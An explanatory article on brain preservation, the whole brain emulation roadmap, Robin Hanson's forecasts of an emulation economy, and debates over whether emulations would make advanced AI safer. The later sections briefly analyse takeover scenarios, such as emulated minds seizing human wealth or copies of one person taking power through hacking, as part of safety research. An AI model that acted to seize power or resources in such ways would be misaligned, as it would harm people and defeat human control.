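# The Brain Preservation Foundation and whole brain emulation in debates on digital minds and the future of AI

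## The foundation's program and the 2008 emulation roadmap

Whole brain emulation means modeling a particular brain on a computer, reproducing its internal causal workings closely enough that the model behaves as that brain would. Uploading means emulating a particular person, usually with the aim that the person survives. The Brain Preservation Foundation (BPF), a nonprofit that Kenneth Hayworth and John Smart founded in 2010, promotes research on preserving human brains well enough that later technology, especially uploading, might revive the people. Emulations also come up in debates about the future of AI, as digital minds that engineers would copy from people rather than design. Both the hope of revival and the forecasts about AI depend on how much of a working mind anyone could rebuild from a brain's fixed structure.

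### The foundation and its prize

The Brain Preservation Foundation says it aims to prevent "informational death", the loss of the cellular detail that makes up a person's memories and mind. It stores no brains and endorses no company. Its main tool was a cash prize. Under the foundation's *Prize Overview*, a winning procedure had to make a brain fit for more than 100 years of storage and keep every branch of every neuron, and every synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), intact and traceable under an electron microscope. The foundation's mission page, *Our Institutional (Scientific & Technical) Mission*, sets a slightly lower target of 99.9 percent of synapses.

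A team at 21st Century Medicine, led by Robert McIntyre, won the small-mammal stage in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the large-mammal stage in 2018 with a pig brain. The team used aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which starts by pumping the fixative glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels to bond proteins in place and halt metabolism. Cryoprotectant follows, so that the tissue can cool to −135 °C and turn glassy without ice damage. In *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* (2018), the Brain Preservation Foundation ruled out biological revival of such a brain and presented the method as a "bridge" to uploading.

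The verdict on the pig brain rests on samples. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, Hayworth watched the brain come out of cold storage, took sections away and imaged one pseudo-randomly chosen spot in each of four, plus several other regions that looked similar. The four widest volumes, which anyone can download and check, total about 72,000 cubic micrometers, less than a ten-thousandth of a cubic millimeter. The foundation had also helped to fund the winning team's experiments, according to its page *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*. Prisco (2016), in *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won*, names Hayworth as one of the rabbit brain's two judges.

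In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, Hayworth (2018) called for turning the method into a hospital procedure for terminal patients. The foundation itself does not yet support offering it to people.

### From a fixed brain to a running one

Hayworth had outlined the whole process in January 2010 in *Killed by bad philosophy*, which describes an imagined woman who walks into a hospital around 2110. Surgeons anesthetize her, connect her circulation to external pumps and perfuse glutaraldehyde to fix her proteins, then osmium tetroxide to fix her lipids. Heavy-metal stains make the cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. Ethanol, then a solvent, then liquid plastic resin replace the water in her tissue, and an oven at 60 °C hardens the resin until her brain and spinal cord form a solid block.

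Machines with heated diamond knives cut the block into strips 100 micrometers thick. Electron microscopes image the surface of a strip, an ion beam removes the top 5 nanometers, and the cycle repeats 20,000 times. This destroys the strip and produces a three-dimensional image with a resolution of 5×5×5 nanometers. Software traces the connections of every neuron and estimates the type and strength of each synapse. Combined with neuroscientists' accumulated knowledge, that map gives the functional properties a simulation needs. Technicians then connect the simulated nerve roots to the sensors and motors of a robot body, set the starting activity to resemble waking from surgery, and run the program. She needs some weeks of practice before she is comfortable in the body.

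In some aneurysm operations, surgeons already cool the brain to about 10 °C, which stops neurons from communicating for up to an hour, and patients go on to lead high-functioning lives. Hayworth infers that a person does not depend on unbroken brain activity, so a static record might be enough. Only the fixing and embedding have to happen at death, and the plastic block could then be stored for a century. The prize-winning method stores the brain cold instead, but after the pig brain had warmed up, its samples still went through osmium, heavy metals and resin in the same order.

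Hayworth called all these steps straightforward extrapolations from existing technology. That is fair for the chemistry and, with a great deal of scaling up, for the microscopy, but much less so for inferring functional properties from a wiring map, which the sketch leaves to a hundred years of future neuroscience.

### The Roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already set out the general scheme in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report that most people call the Roadmap. It built on a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The Roadmap divides the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and simulating the model on a large enough computer. Its working hypothesis is that a complete database of the brain's parts, together with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to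 moment, would be enough to emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought.

They also give the difference between emulation and simulation a formal statement. Take a system whose state x changes by a rule f that depends on its inputs I, and whose outputs O come from the state by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if F = f as well, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of states. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs diverge, so no model would pass the strict test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise, so that the model follows a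 course the original could have taken.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

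The Roadmap grades success in emulation. A parts list (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines them (2) are preliminaries. At grade 3 the model produces basic brain activity of the right kind, such as slow-wave sleep, and at grade 4 it produces the full range of human behavior and learning. At grade 5 the model's activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and the model keeps most of that person's memories and skills. At grade 6 an emulation can fill a social role such as a job (6a), have the same kind of conscious experience as the original (6b), or count as a continuation of the original person (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave grade 6 aside. The economy of emulated workers that Robin Hanson forecasts requires 6a, while a patient who hopes to wake up needs 6c, which Hayworth defends with a theory of the self based on memory.

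The Roadmap assumes scale separation, meaning that at some level of detail the brain's larger, slower processes stop depending on exactly what happens below that level. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom, but they have no similar shortcut for a turbulent fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect. They describe how detailed a model could be using eleven levels adapted from John Fiala, a workshop participant.

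| Level | Model | What it represents | Storage for a human brain (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing | No estimate |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | 0.00003 |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing properties, firing state, changing synapses | 8,000 |
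| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages | 10,000 |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds protein concentrations and gene expression | 10⁷ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins assemble | 10⁸ |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds their locations and the cell's inner geometry | 10⁹ |
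| 10 | Single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

Participants in an informal poll at the workshop roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6, with scans at 5×5×50 nanometers. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. Fiala expected that capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything neurons compute would take level 6 or finer. The poll is weak support for such an important estimate. It recorded the opinions of about a dozen interested people in 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't present it as anything more.

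Level 5 shows how the Roadmap's dates arise. The model cuts the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, small stretches of cell that the program updates one by one. Each update takes about 10³ arithmetic operations, and there are 10⁴ updates for every second of brain time:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second (FLOPS)

The printed table gives the 10³ as a figure per millisecond, but the total follows only if it applies to each time step. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, as in the trend for supercomputers, a machine that fast would cost $1 million in 2033. If it grows tenfold every 6.4 years, as in the trend for ordinary computers, the date is 2068. With a budget of $1 billion, the dates would be about 2022 and 2049. Level 6, the next level down, needs a thousand times the computing power, which delays the $1 million dates by 11 years, to 2044, and by 19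 years, to 2087. Both delays are shorter than the 35-year gap between the two trends. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

Processing speed has since become less of a concern. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations at mammalian scale. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with much simpler neuron models than the Roadmap's level 5 would take around 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is well within reach. But it would also take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest single graphics processor they cite has 288 gigabytes.

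### Where preservation fits

The process described in the Roadmap starts with a preserved brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected early scanning to destroy the brain, and thought the fixation methods of 2008 were probably inadequate for a whole one. The foundation's prize addressed that gap. Long-term storage also allows microscopes, tracing software and neuron models to be developed in any order and decades apart, provided somebody keeps the brain cold in the meantime. Biostasis practitioners tend to share the foundation's bet on emulation. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), 14 respondents, or 64 percent, expected emulation to become available before either conventional cell repair or molecular nanotechnology.

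The two projects share people too. Hayworth and Hanson both took part in the 2007 workshop, and a footnote credits Hayworth with text in the chapter on scanning. That chapter estimates that 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each could image a human brain in under four years, if only a tenth of the tissue needs the finest resolution. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Advisory Board* page lists nine of the workshop's 13 named participants, including Hayworth, as well as Sandberg. Because of this overlap, the Roadmap is weak independent support for the foundation's program.

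Which of levels 4 to 6 a preserved brain could support depends on what preservation keeps. According to *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation keeps the connectome, the complete map of neurons and the synapses between them, and probably keeps proteins, lipids, carbohydrates and nucleic acids in place. It halts brain activity and lets electrochemical gradients dissipate.

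Level 4 is therefore the best prospect. The wiring is preserved, and the loss of the firing state may not matter if people do recover after the brain goes electrically silent, but a modeler would still have to work out each neuron's firing properties and each synapse's behavior. A level 5 model could use the ion channels that remain in place, but it would need typical values for voltages and ion concentrations. Level 6 is a worse prospect. The prize judges did not test for metabolites or neurotransmitters, and a modeler would probably have to estimate most of their concentrations from other brains.

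### Structure without recordings

By September 2025, when Zanichelli and colleagues took stock, the mapping of brains had come a long way. Researchers had complete connectomes of adult fruit flies. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original map of the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Human tissue lagged far behind. The largest sample at synaptic resolution was about one cubic millimeter of cortex, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and annotators had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. (One table in the report misprints the share as 0.000001 percent.)

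Size alone makes the next step very difficult. At $100 a neuron, the Roadmap's round figure of 10¹¹ neurons would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a young fish. The images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues report, 128-fold, would reduce that to about 20 million terabytes. These obstacles are matters of cost, however, and costs of this kind have been falling.

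Structure-to-function inference means working out how neurons and synapses behave from their preserved anatomy and molecules, without recordings of the living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem. Sandberg and Bostrom had already collected mixed evidence on whether structure reveals function. Synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side mostly excite the next neuron, and those with a thin layer mostly inhibit it. But some synapses are "silent" because they lack AMPA receptors, and they look like any others in electron micrographs. For one class of cortical neuron, some studies found a link between a cell's shape and its firing pattern and others found none.

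Molecular staining might help with the silent synapses, since a well-fixed brain should still contain their receptors. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest array tomography, in which technicians stain ultrathin slices with fluorescent antibodies before imaging them with an electron microscope. Generic values are a poor substitute for such measurements. Modelers have found that quite different sets of ion-channel strengths can produce the same activity, but the sets that work form isolated groups, and a model needs fairly precise values to fall within one.

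This difficulty affects all brain emulation, but it is worst for preserved brains, because researchers can't record their activity. With a living animal, they can use some recordings to tune a model's parameters and hold back others to check its predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules that link structure to function in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both. They would then apply those rules to larger brains that nobody can record in full, and an emulation of a preserved person would depend entirely on the rules.

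Checking the result would also be hard. The Roadmap's limiting case for grade 6a is a personalized Turing test, in which people who knew the original person cannot tell the emulation's answers from that person's. A good enough imitation built from diaries and letters might pass much of this test without being an emulation.

### Hendricks's objection and what experts expect

Merkle's *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?* quotes a September 2015 *MIT Technology Review* article by the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, which called reanimation or simulation "an abjectly false hope" and denied that the technology to preserve the relevant features, or to read them back out, existed even in principle. A reader's comment under Ruzeil's post *MIT Technology Review* (2015) gives the main argument, apparently in Hendricks's own words. The argument is that scientists have the full connectome of *C. elegans*,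 so if they could upload any brain it should be this worm's, but a static map of those connections "lacks most of the information necessary" to simulate its mind.

In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth objects to judging the idea by what cryonics companies such as Alcor sell rather than by what serious research could achieve in principle. The Brain Preservation Foundation itself partly agrees with Hendricks. On its home page, it accepts that the connectome alone may not be enough to preserve memory, but adds that the prize-winning method also seems to preserve the molecular features of synapses.

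Later work has weakened the first half of Hendricks's case, since the rabbit and pig brains were well preserved wherever the judges looked. The second half, about reading the information back, has held up better, though not in its strongest form. Zanichelli and colleagues describe whole-brain fly models, built from the connectome, that correctly predicted neural responses and circuit functions in feeding and grooming, so wiring evidently carries a good deal of usable information. But Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that feeding is instinctive, not something an individual fly learned. Recovering a learned memory from a fixed brain would be far stronger evidence for the foundation's program.

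The foundation has said that it will campaign for public preservation services only once a minority consensus of neuroscientists thinks the method preserves memories. The closest measure of their opinion is a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. The median respondent saw a 40 percent chance that, in theory, an emulation could reproduce the long-term memories of a preserved brain using recordings only from other members of its species. With recordings from the same animal, the figure rose to 62 percent. The median estimate for the first human emulation was around 2125, much later than the Roadmap's hardware estimates. However, fewer than one in eight of those invited replied, and the survey's lead author advises the foundation.

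Physicians are less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 US doctors in October 2025. The doctors were asked to imagine a patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose brain proved intact down to its synapses and key molecules. They gave a median probability of 25.5 percent that the brain still held enough of the information behind memory and personality that revival might one day be possible. They were not estimating how often real preservations would go that well, and the question did not mention emulation. Asked more simply whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9 percent found the idea plausible and 47 percent implausible. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, which could mean that knowledge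 builds confidence or that people already drawn to life extension read up on preservation.

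## "The Age of Em" and the forecast that emulations come before AI

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, describes a society of "ems", his word for working emulations of human brains. Most of the book explores what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change. This scenario reflects his forecast that ems will arrive before de novo AI, which people design or train instead of copying it from a particular brain, but that forecast has held up much worse than the book's economics.

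### Copying a mind instead of designing one

The blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, summarizes Hanson's account as saying that ems require progress in scanning, neuroscience and computer hardware. These match the Roadmap's three stages. Neuroscience only has to supply a model of each type of cell, not a theory of intelligence, because the arrangement of the cells already contains whatever makes the person intelligent.

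Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation has the further advantage of a well-defined goal, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. This is a reason to expect steadier planning, though not necessarily faster progress.

Hanson gave a more general argument when announcing a bet on the question with Joshua Fox. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have accumulated many small adaptations to their surroundings, and anyone who redesigns such a system from scratch has to reinvent them. The human mind is one of the most intricate such systems, and the world economy has adapted to its details. Hanson therefore expects artificial minds that copy most of that detail to have a large advantage.

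Alexander draws the opposite lesson from history. Engineers built car engines without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. Even copying biology closely is hard, he adds, and in 2016 researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm. The two sets of examples differ because an engine only has to turn a shaft, while much of a language's value lies in its accumulated detail. The disagreement is therefore about whether intelligence is more like an engine or a language.

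Hanson also roughly estimated AI's pace by informally asking AI experts he met, who said that their own fields had covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At a constant rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years (Alexander reports Hanson's conclusion as at least 400), while he expected ems in roughly a century. Alexander saw a double standard, because Hanson set aside published surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, but for emulation he relied on a few hopeful futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, asked no neuroscientist for a date.

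At a seminar that MIT IDE reported on, Hanson called ems "a good guess" for the next transition on the scale of farming or industry. In *The Age of Em*, he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if its key assumptions held, and at least 10 percent overall.

### An economy of copied workers

Today an employer who wants another skilled worker has to find one among a limited number of people. With ems, the employer could train one and "copy it a million times", in the words of the book's publicity, which the Future of Humanity Institute reprinted. Firms could then manufacture labor as they do machines, for as long as each extra unit pays for itself.

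An invented example shows how copying ems lowers wages. Suppose the hardware to run one em rents for $2 an hour, including power and cooling, and human bookkeepers earn $30. The first firm to copy a trained bookkeeper can charge $25 an hour and keep $23. Rivals make copies too and charge $20, then $10, and as long as the price stays above $2, someone can profit by running another copy. The expansion stops at $2 because a lower price would not cover the rent. If the rent later drops to $1, the wage falls to $1 too, and a human bookkeeper can't live on either wage.

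The same competition determines who gets copied. Suppose em bookkeepers each settle four accounts an hour and charge 50 cents an account. Then a firm finds one who can settle five. Her copies can charge 40 cents and still earn $2 an hour, enough to pay their rent, but at that price the others earn only $1.60 and have to stop. Hanson calls all the ems descended from one person a clan. In *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book* (Cerullo, 2016), he said that most ems would come from the few hundred biggest clans.

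Copying also allows short-lived workers. An em can make a copy, called a "spur," for a single task, and the spur ends when the task is done. In one of Alexander's illustrations, a hospital saves a copy of a surgeon em after a good night's sleep. Each copy made from it operates until it tires, then ends, and a fresh one takes the next patient. In another, an original takes a vacation every day while a thousand copies, each remembering a life of leisure, work for 24 hours and stop, so about 99.9 percent of the ems are working at any moment.

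Hanson uses research on fatigue to estimate a typical spur's length. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent for each minute of rest, so an hour or so is a natural stretch between breaks. Using spurs has limits, as he pointed out to a commenter at Econlib, because in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. It also requires ems who accept that spurs end. Hanson expects competition to favor such ems, though whether ending a copy wrongs anyone is a separate moral question.

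The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and the supply of labor partly limits its growth. Hanson estimates the em economy's doubling time from how fast machines could reproduce themselves. Some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. He gets a similar range, one week to one month, by assuming that the next jump in growth will match the earlier jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. He uses one month for the rest of the book.

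Twelve doublings would make the economy about 4,100 times larger in a year. Hanson expects this era to last only a year or two, though fast-running ems would experience millennia in that time. Ordinary people would lose their jobs, but those who owned shares or land could become very rich.

### Caplan's and Alexander's objections

In a June 2016 review at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules could slow the building of new factories, key resources could run short, and humans, working at their usual speed, would have to do whatever ems did badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry, and that his book describes what happens after people overcome the obstacles. Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: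 Reply to Robin* that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles.

Caplan has the stronger argument, at least on the number. The printer estimate leaves out the mines, power plants and permits that a printer depends on. The historical estimate extrapolates from two earlier jumps, and Hanson himself calls it a weak clue.

Caplan also objects that if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they will pick docile workaholics with little private life, and most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behavior will be wrong. Alexander expects a worse outcome, in which employers could give ems the software equivalent of stimulants, or take control of their reward centers, until they no longer had a thought unrelated to the task.

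In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that much of what looks like waste in a human worker is useful. Breaks raise output even among motivated people, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and workers who attend to office politics often outperform those who only do their assigned tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that thoughtless ems would win at first, though Hanson limits his claim to the early em era.

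Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether ems would be coerced into working. Hanson thinks threats of pain motivate only routine physical labor, and that ems will resemble today's few hundred most productive people, who work without being tortured. Caplan notes that those people can quit their jobs. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Whether employers coerced ems would therefore depend largely on whether the law let ems leave.

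Caplan doubts, too, that human owners would keep their wealth for long. Suppose each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it. If about 100 generations pass in one calendar year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

Hanson responded that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" that ems would spare human retirees, because both would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan's figure of 0.5 percent is a guess, but his calculation shows how even a small risk adds up when ems live so much faster than humans.

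A more basic problem is that cheaper, specialized AI might take the jobs before ems could. An em uses a whole brain's processing for every task. A program that did the same task on a tenth of the hardware would undersell it, through the same competition that sets em wages. Hanson's book includes widespread automation and leaves ems the more mentally demanding work, but that division lasts only as long as software is worse at such work. When the writer Calum Chace called Hanson's low expectations of AI dogmatic, Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em* that Chace's opposite view was no less dogmatic. That reply fairly answers the charge but gives no reason to think ems would be cheaper.

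### Which technology is arriving first

As of December 2026, AI built without copying a brain is well ahead of emulation. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues described connectome-based models of whole brains in 2025, but those were models of fly brains.

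Hanson has bet money with the forecaster Matthew Barnett on whether ems will come before de novo artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Barnett asked users of the prediction site Metaculus about the bet in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. Around September 2024, the 71 people who had answered gave Hanson a 3 percent chance. They gave him a 1 percent chance of winning a separate bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

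Hanson's bet with Joshua Fox, made at even odds, will be settled when nonbiological minds of at least human level first control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson wins if emulations control more of it than other AI does at that point, and Fox wins if other AI controls more. The loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in a stock index fund has become. For unclear cases, Hanson and Fox described a spectrum from an emulation of a particular brain's cell connections to general algorithms of the kind found in AI journals. Today's language models are close to the algorithm end, so Fox would win if the moment came now.

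Hanson's argument about inherited detail has held up better than the forecast he based on it. Language models learn much of what people have worked out from vast amounts of human writing, without a brain scan. Hanson allowed for "new frameworks" that transfer most of the detail from old systems, but he did not foresee that text would be so much easier to learn from than brain tissue.

Hanson's broader expectation of faster growth doesn't depend on ems. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he predicted a transition sometime in the next few centuries, lasting about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. The forecasts in *The Age of Em* do depend on which technology causes the transition, though Hanson (2017) wrote that they depend little on when it happens.

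### What applies to any copyable worker

A trained AI model is as easy to copy as an em. Wherever it can do a whole job without human help, competition should push the price of that job towards the cost of running the model, even though nobody pays the model a wage. Hanson told another commenter at Econlib that ems cost something to run whether or not anyone pays them, and the same is true of software. Firms can also start a copy of a model for one task and end it afterwards, much like a spur, and they face the same loss if the copy would have learned something useful on the job. As with ems, a few of the best models may do most of the work.

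The parts Hanson inferred from human nature, such as the need for breaks, loyalty within clans and the wish to retire, don't carry over. His hope that ems would respect human property doesn't either, since it relied partly on their social ties to ordinary people.

The argument over growth has continued with AI in place of ems. Caplan describes in *Explosive Growth Bet* how he and Barnett came to bet on it. According to Metaculus, Caplan wins if world output never exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30 percent before 2043, and its forecasters gave him an 88 percent chance. In August 2026 another group signed the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew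 Ho, so MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent.

Even at 15 percent growth a year, the economy would take about five years to double, some 60 times as long as Hanson's figure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US growth of only 2.5 percent a year and small declines in the share of people working or looking for work. Copyable labor may still transform the economy, but few respondents expected that to happen by 2030.

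### Who would pay to revive a preserved person?

Hanson has supported the Brain Preservation Foundation for years and sits on its advisory board. In his blog post *Brain Prize Eval Fund Near Enough*, he mentions giving $5,000 towards the cost of judging its prize. He also offered to bet up to $5,000 that plastination, which fills the brain with plastic-like chemicals, was more likely than cryonics to win the full prize. Nobody had accepted at the time. The eventual winner combined a chemical fixative with cold storage. The foundation turned down $10,000 from the cryonics company Alcor, in case people thought the money had influenced the judges, but the fund had reached its $25,000 goal by January 2013.

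If Hanson's economics is right, most people in storage can expect little help from employers. Firms would want the few hundred most productive minds, and Hanson expects the vast majority of working ems to be near the age of peak productivity. Many preserved patients would be old, with skills decades out of date. They might have an advantage early on, but only if they had exceptional talents. If scanning still destroys the brain, a firm may find it easier to use one already in storage than to persuade a healthy star worker to die.

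Savings are a better prospect. If a trust kept a patient's money invested and its value grew as fast as Hanson's economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Once revived, the person could also live cheaply by running slowly. In Alexander's example, an em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed has $10 invested at 1 percent. The interest of 10 cents a year would pay for running at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely, although the em would experience only about a week every 20 years.

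All this assumes that the trust survives and that someone is obliged to spend its money on revival. If AI takes the jobs first, even exceptional patients no longer appeal to employers, and revival depends on savings or on people who want a particular patient back.

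## Whether emulations would make advanced AI safer

Some researchers want emulations in case AI far beyond human ability would be dangerous. Copies of trusted people might help to control such AI, or emulations might be a safer thing to build instead. In May 2023 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports ambitious technologies, brought about thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether this could work. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) says the plan would work only if AGI does not arrive very soon and a concerted effort could speed up emulation considerably without creating serious new risks. The plan also assumes that emulations would be safer than other AI.

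### Inherited values

The simplest argument for that assumption has two premises. An accurate copy of a person keeps that person's values, and a powerful mind with ordinary human values is much safer than one whose values designers have to specify. If people are going to create minds more powerful than their own, they should therefore start by copying a human. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, Salamon supports the second premise by arguing that most ways of changing the world on a large scale would kill people, and that designed minds could probably have a far wider range of values than animals, whose values already differ starkly. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao 2024) reports that participants at Foresight's 2024 workshop in Berkeley listed "solves alignment", meaning that it gives AI goals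 that suit people, among the benefits of accurate emulation.

The first premise requires a very good copy. Neuroscientists have well-tested equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, and most current models leave those changes out. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not learn. Small errors in the rules for learning could matter a great deal, and a slightly inaccurate emulation might turn out "effectively drunk or insane". Although people can often still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue, common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a change to one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style.

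Even a perfect copy would live under very strange conditions, perhaps isolated, sped up and open to editing. Salamon notes that whoever controls an emulation could restore an earlier copy every time its goals changed, and that competition might favor minds with useful job skills and little else that people value. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarizes an interview in which the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn worried about highly capable emulations that had given up part of their humanity for some other advantage. Maria Avramidou was more hopeful at the 2024 workshop. She argued that copying removes the need to specify a mind's initial values, and that later drift in those values depends on an environment people can shape.

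Ordinary human values also include ambition. Salamon warns that copies of one person could take over through economic means or hacking. Someone who would never seize power as an ordinary citizen might behave differently as a million fast copies.

The argument is therefore about where a mind starts, and it was more persuasive when the alternative to an emulation was a designed mind that nobody could examine. Developers can now inspect, test and retrain a language model. The memo gives this as a reason to doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than a language model, but that reason holds only to the extent that the inspection works.

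### A head start for safety research

Suppose that the first project to emulate a person is years ahead of its rivals, that its emulations think much faster than people, and that safety research mostly needs time to think. The project could then work out safety measures before anyone builds dangerous AI. Salamon uses the United States' four-year lead in building the atomic bomb, and a speed-up of a thousand:

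4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

The thousandfold speedup is the weakest part. An emulation has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every processor has to finish one step before any can begin the next. At N times human speed, each step can last only 100/N microseconds. The memo assumes 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly the number needed to hold a brain's synapses in memory, and each chip needs about 11 microseconds to compute its share of a step. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves time for the chips to communicate. At ten times, it lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the computation alone. At a thousand times, it lasts a tenth of a microsecond, less than a message takes to cross the network and come back.

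At five times human speed, Salamon's four years become 20. Each emulation would also cost about $40,000 an hour to run, and 1 percent of the AI chips forecast for 2027 could support only about 50 of them. Purpose-built hardware might do better, but would have to run an emulation 200 times faster to restore the original figure.

Fast emulations would also have to wait for their computers. At a thousandfold speed, an experiment that takes a month of computer time lasts 83 subjective years. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because emulated researchers could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing. But 4,000 subjective years of thought would leave time for only four years of experiments. The leading project also would not have to spend its time on safety, since emulated researchers could design AGI faster too.

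### Familiar minds and a second transition

Another argument is that governments and companies could prepare for emulations, because people know a good deal about how humans respond to pay, threats and temptation. If emulations were the first powerful digital minds, governments and companies would also have some practice before stranger ones arrived. Salamon adds that emulations might coordinate more easily, which could weaken the pressure to skip safety work in an arms race, and that potentially immortal minds might take a longer view.

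But Salamon also says that emulation is "not a stable state". Unless all research stops, emulated scientists will eventually build AGI, so a world that gets emulations first goes through two dangerous transitions. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, p₁ the chance during the arrival of emulations, and p₂ the chance when AI follows them. Emulations should come first only if

p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂ < p₀

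Suppose, using invented numbers, that emulations would halve the risk from AI, from 20 to 10 percent. They would then reduce the total risk only if the emulation transition itself carried a risk below about 11 percent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coauthored the Roadmap, weighs the same trade-off in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considers whether emulations would be better understood than AI, inherit human motives, and lead to a slower rise in machine ability. He thinks developing emulations first would probably make the later AI transition less risky, but once he includes the risk of the emulation transition, he finds it very unclear which order is safer. Pursuing emulation first looks attractive to him only if one is quite pessimistic about how well biological humans would manage AI. Bostrom also warns that people who aim for emulation may instead get neuromorphic AI, which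 borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any individual.

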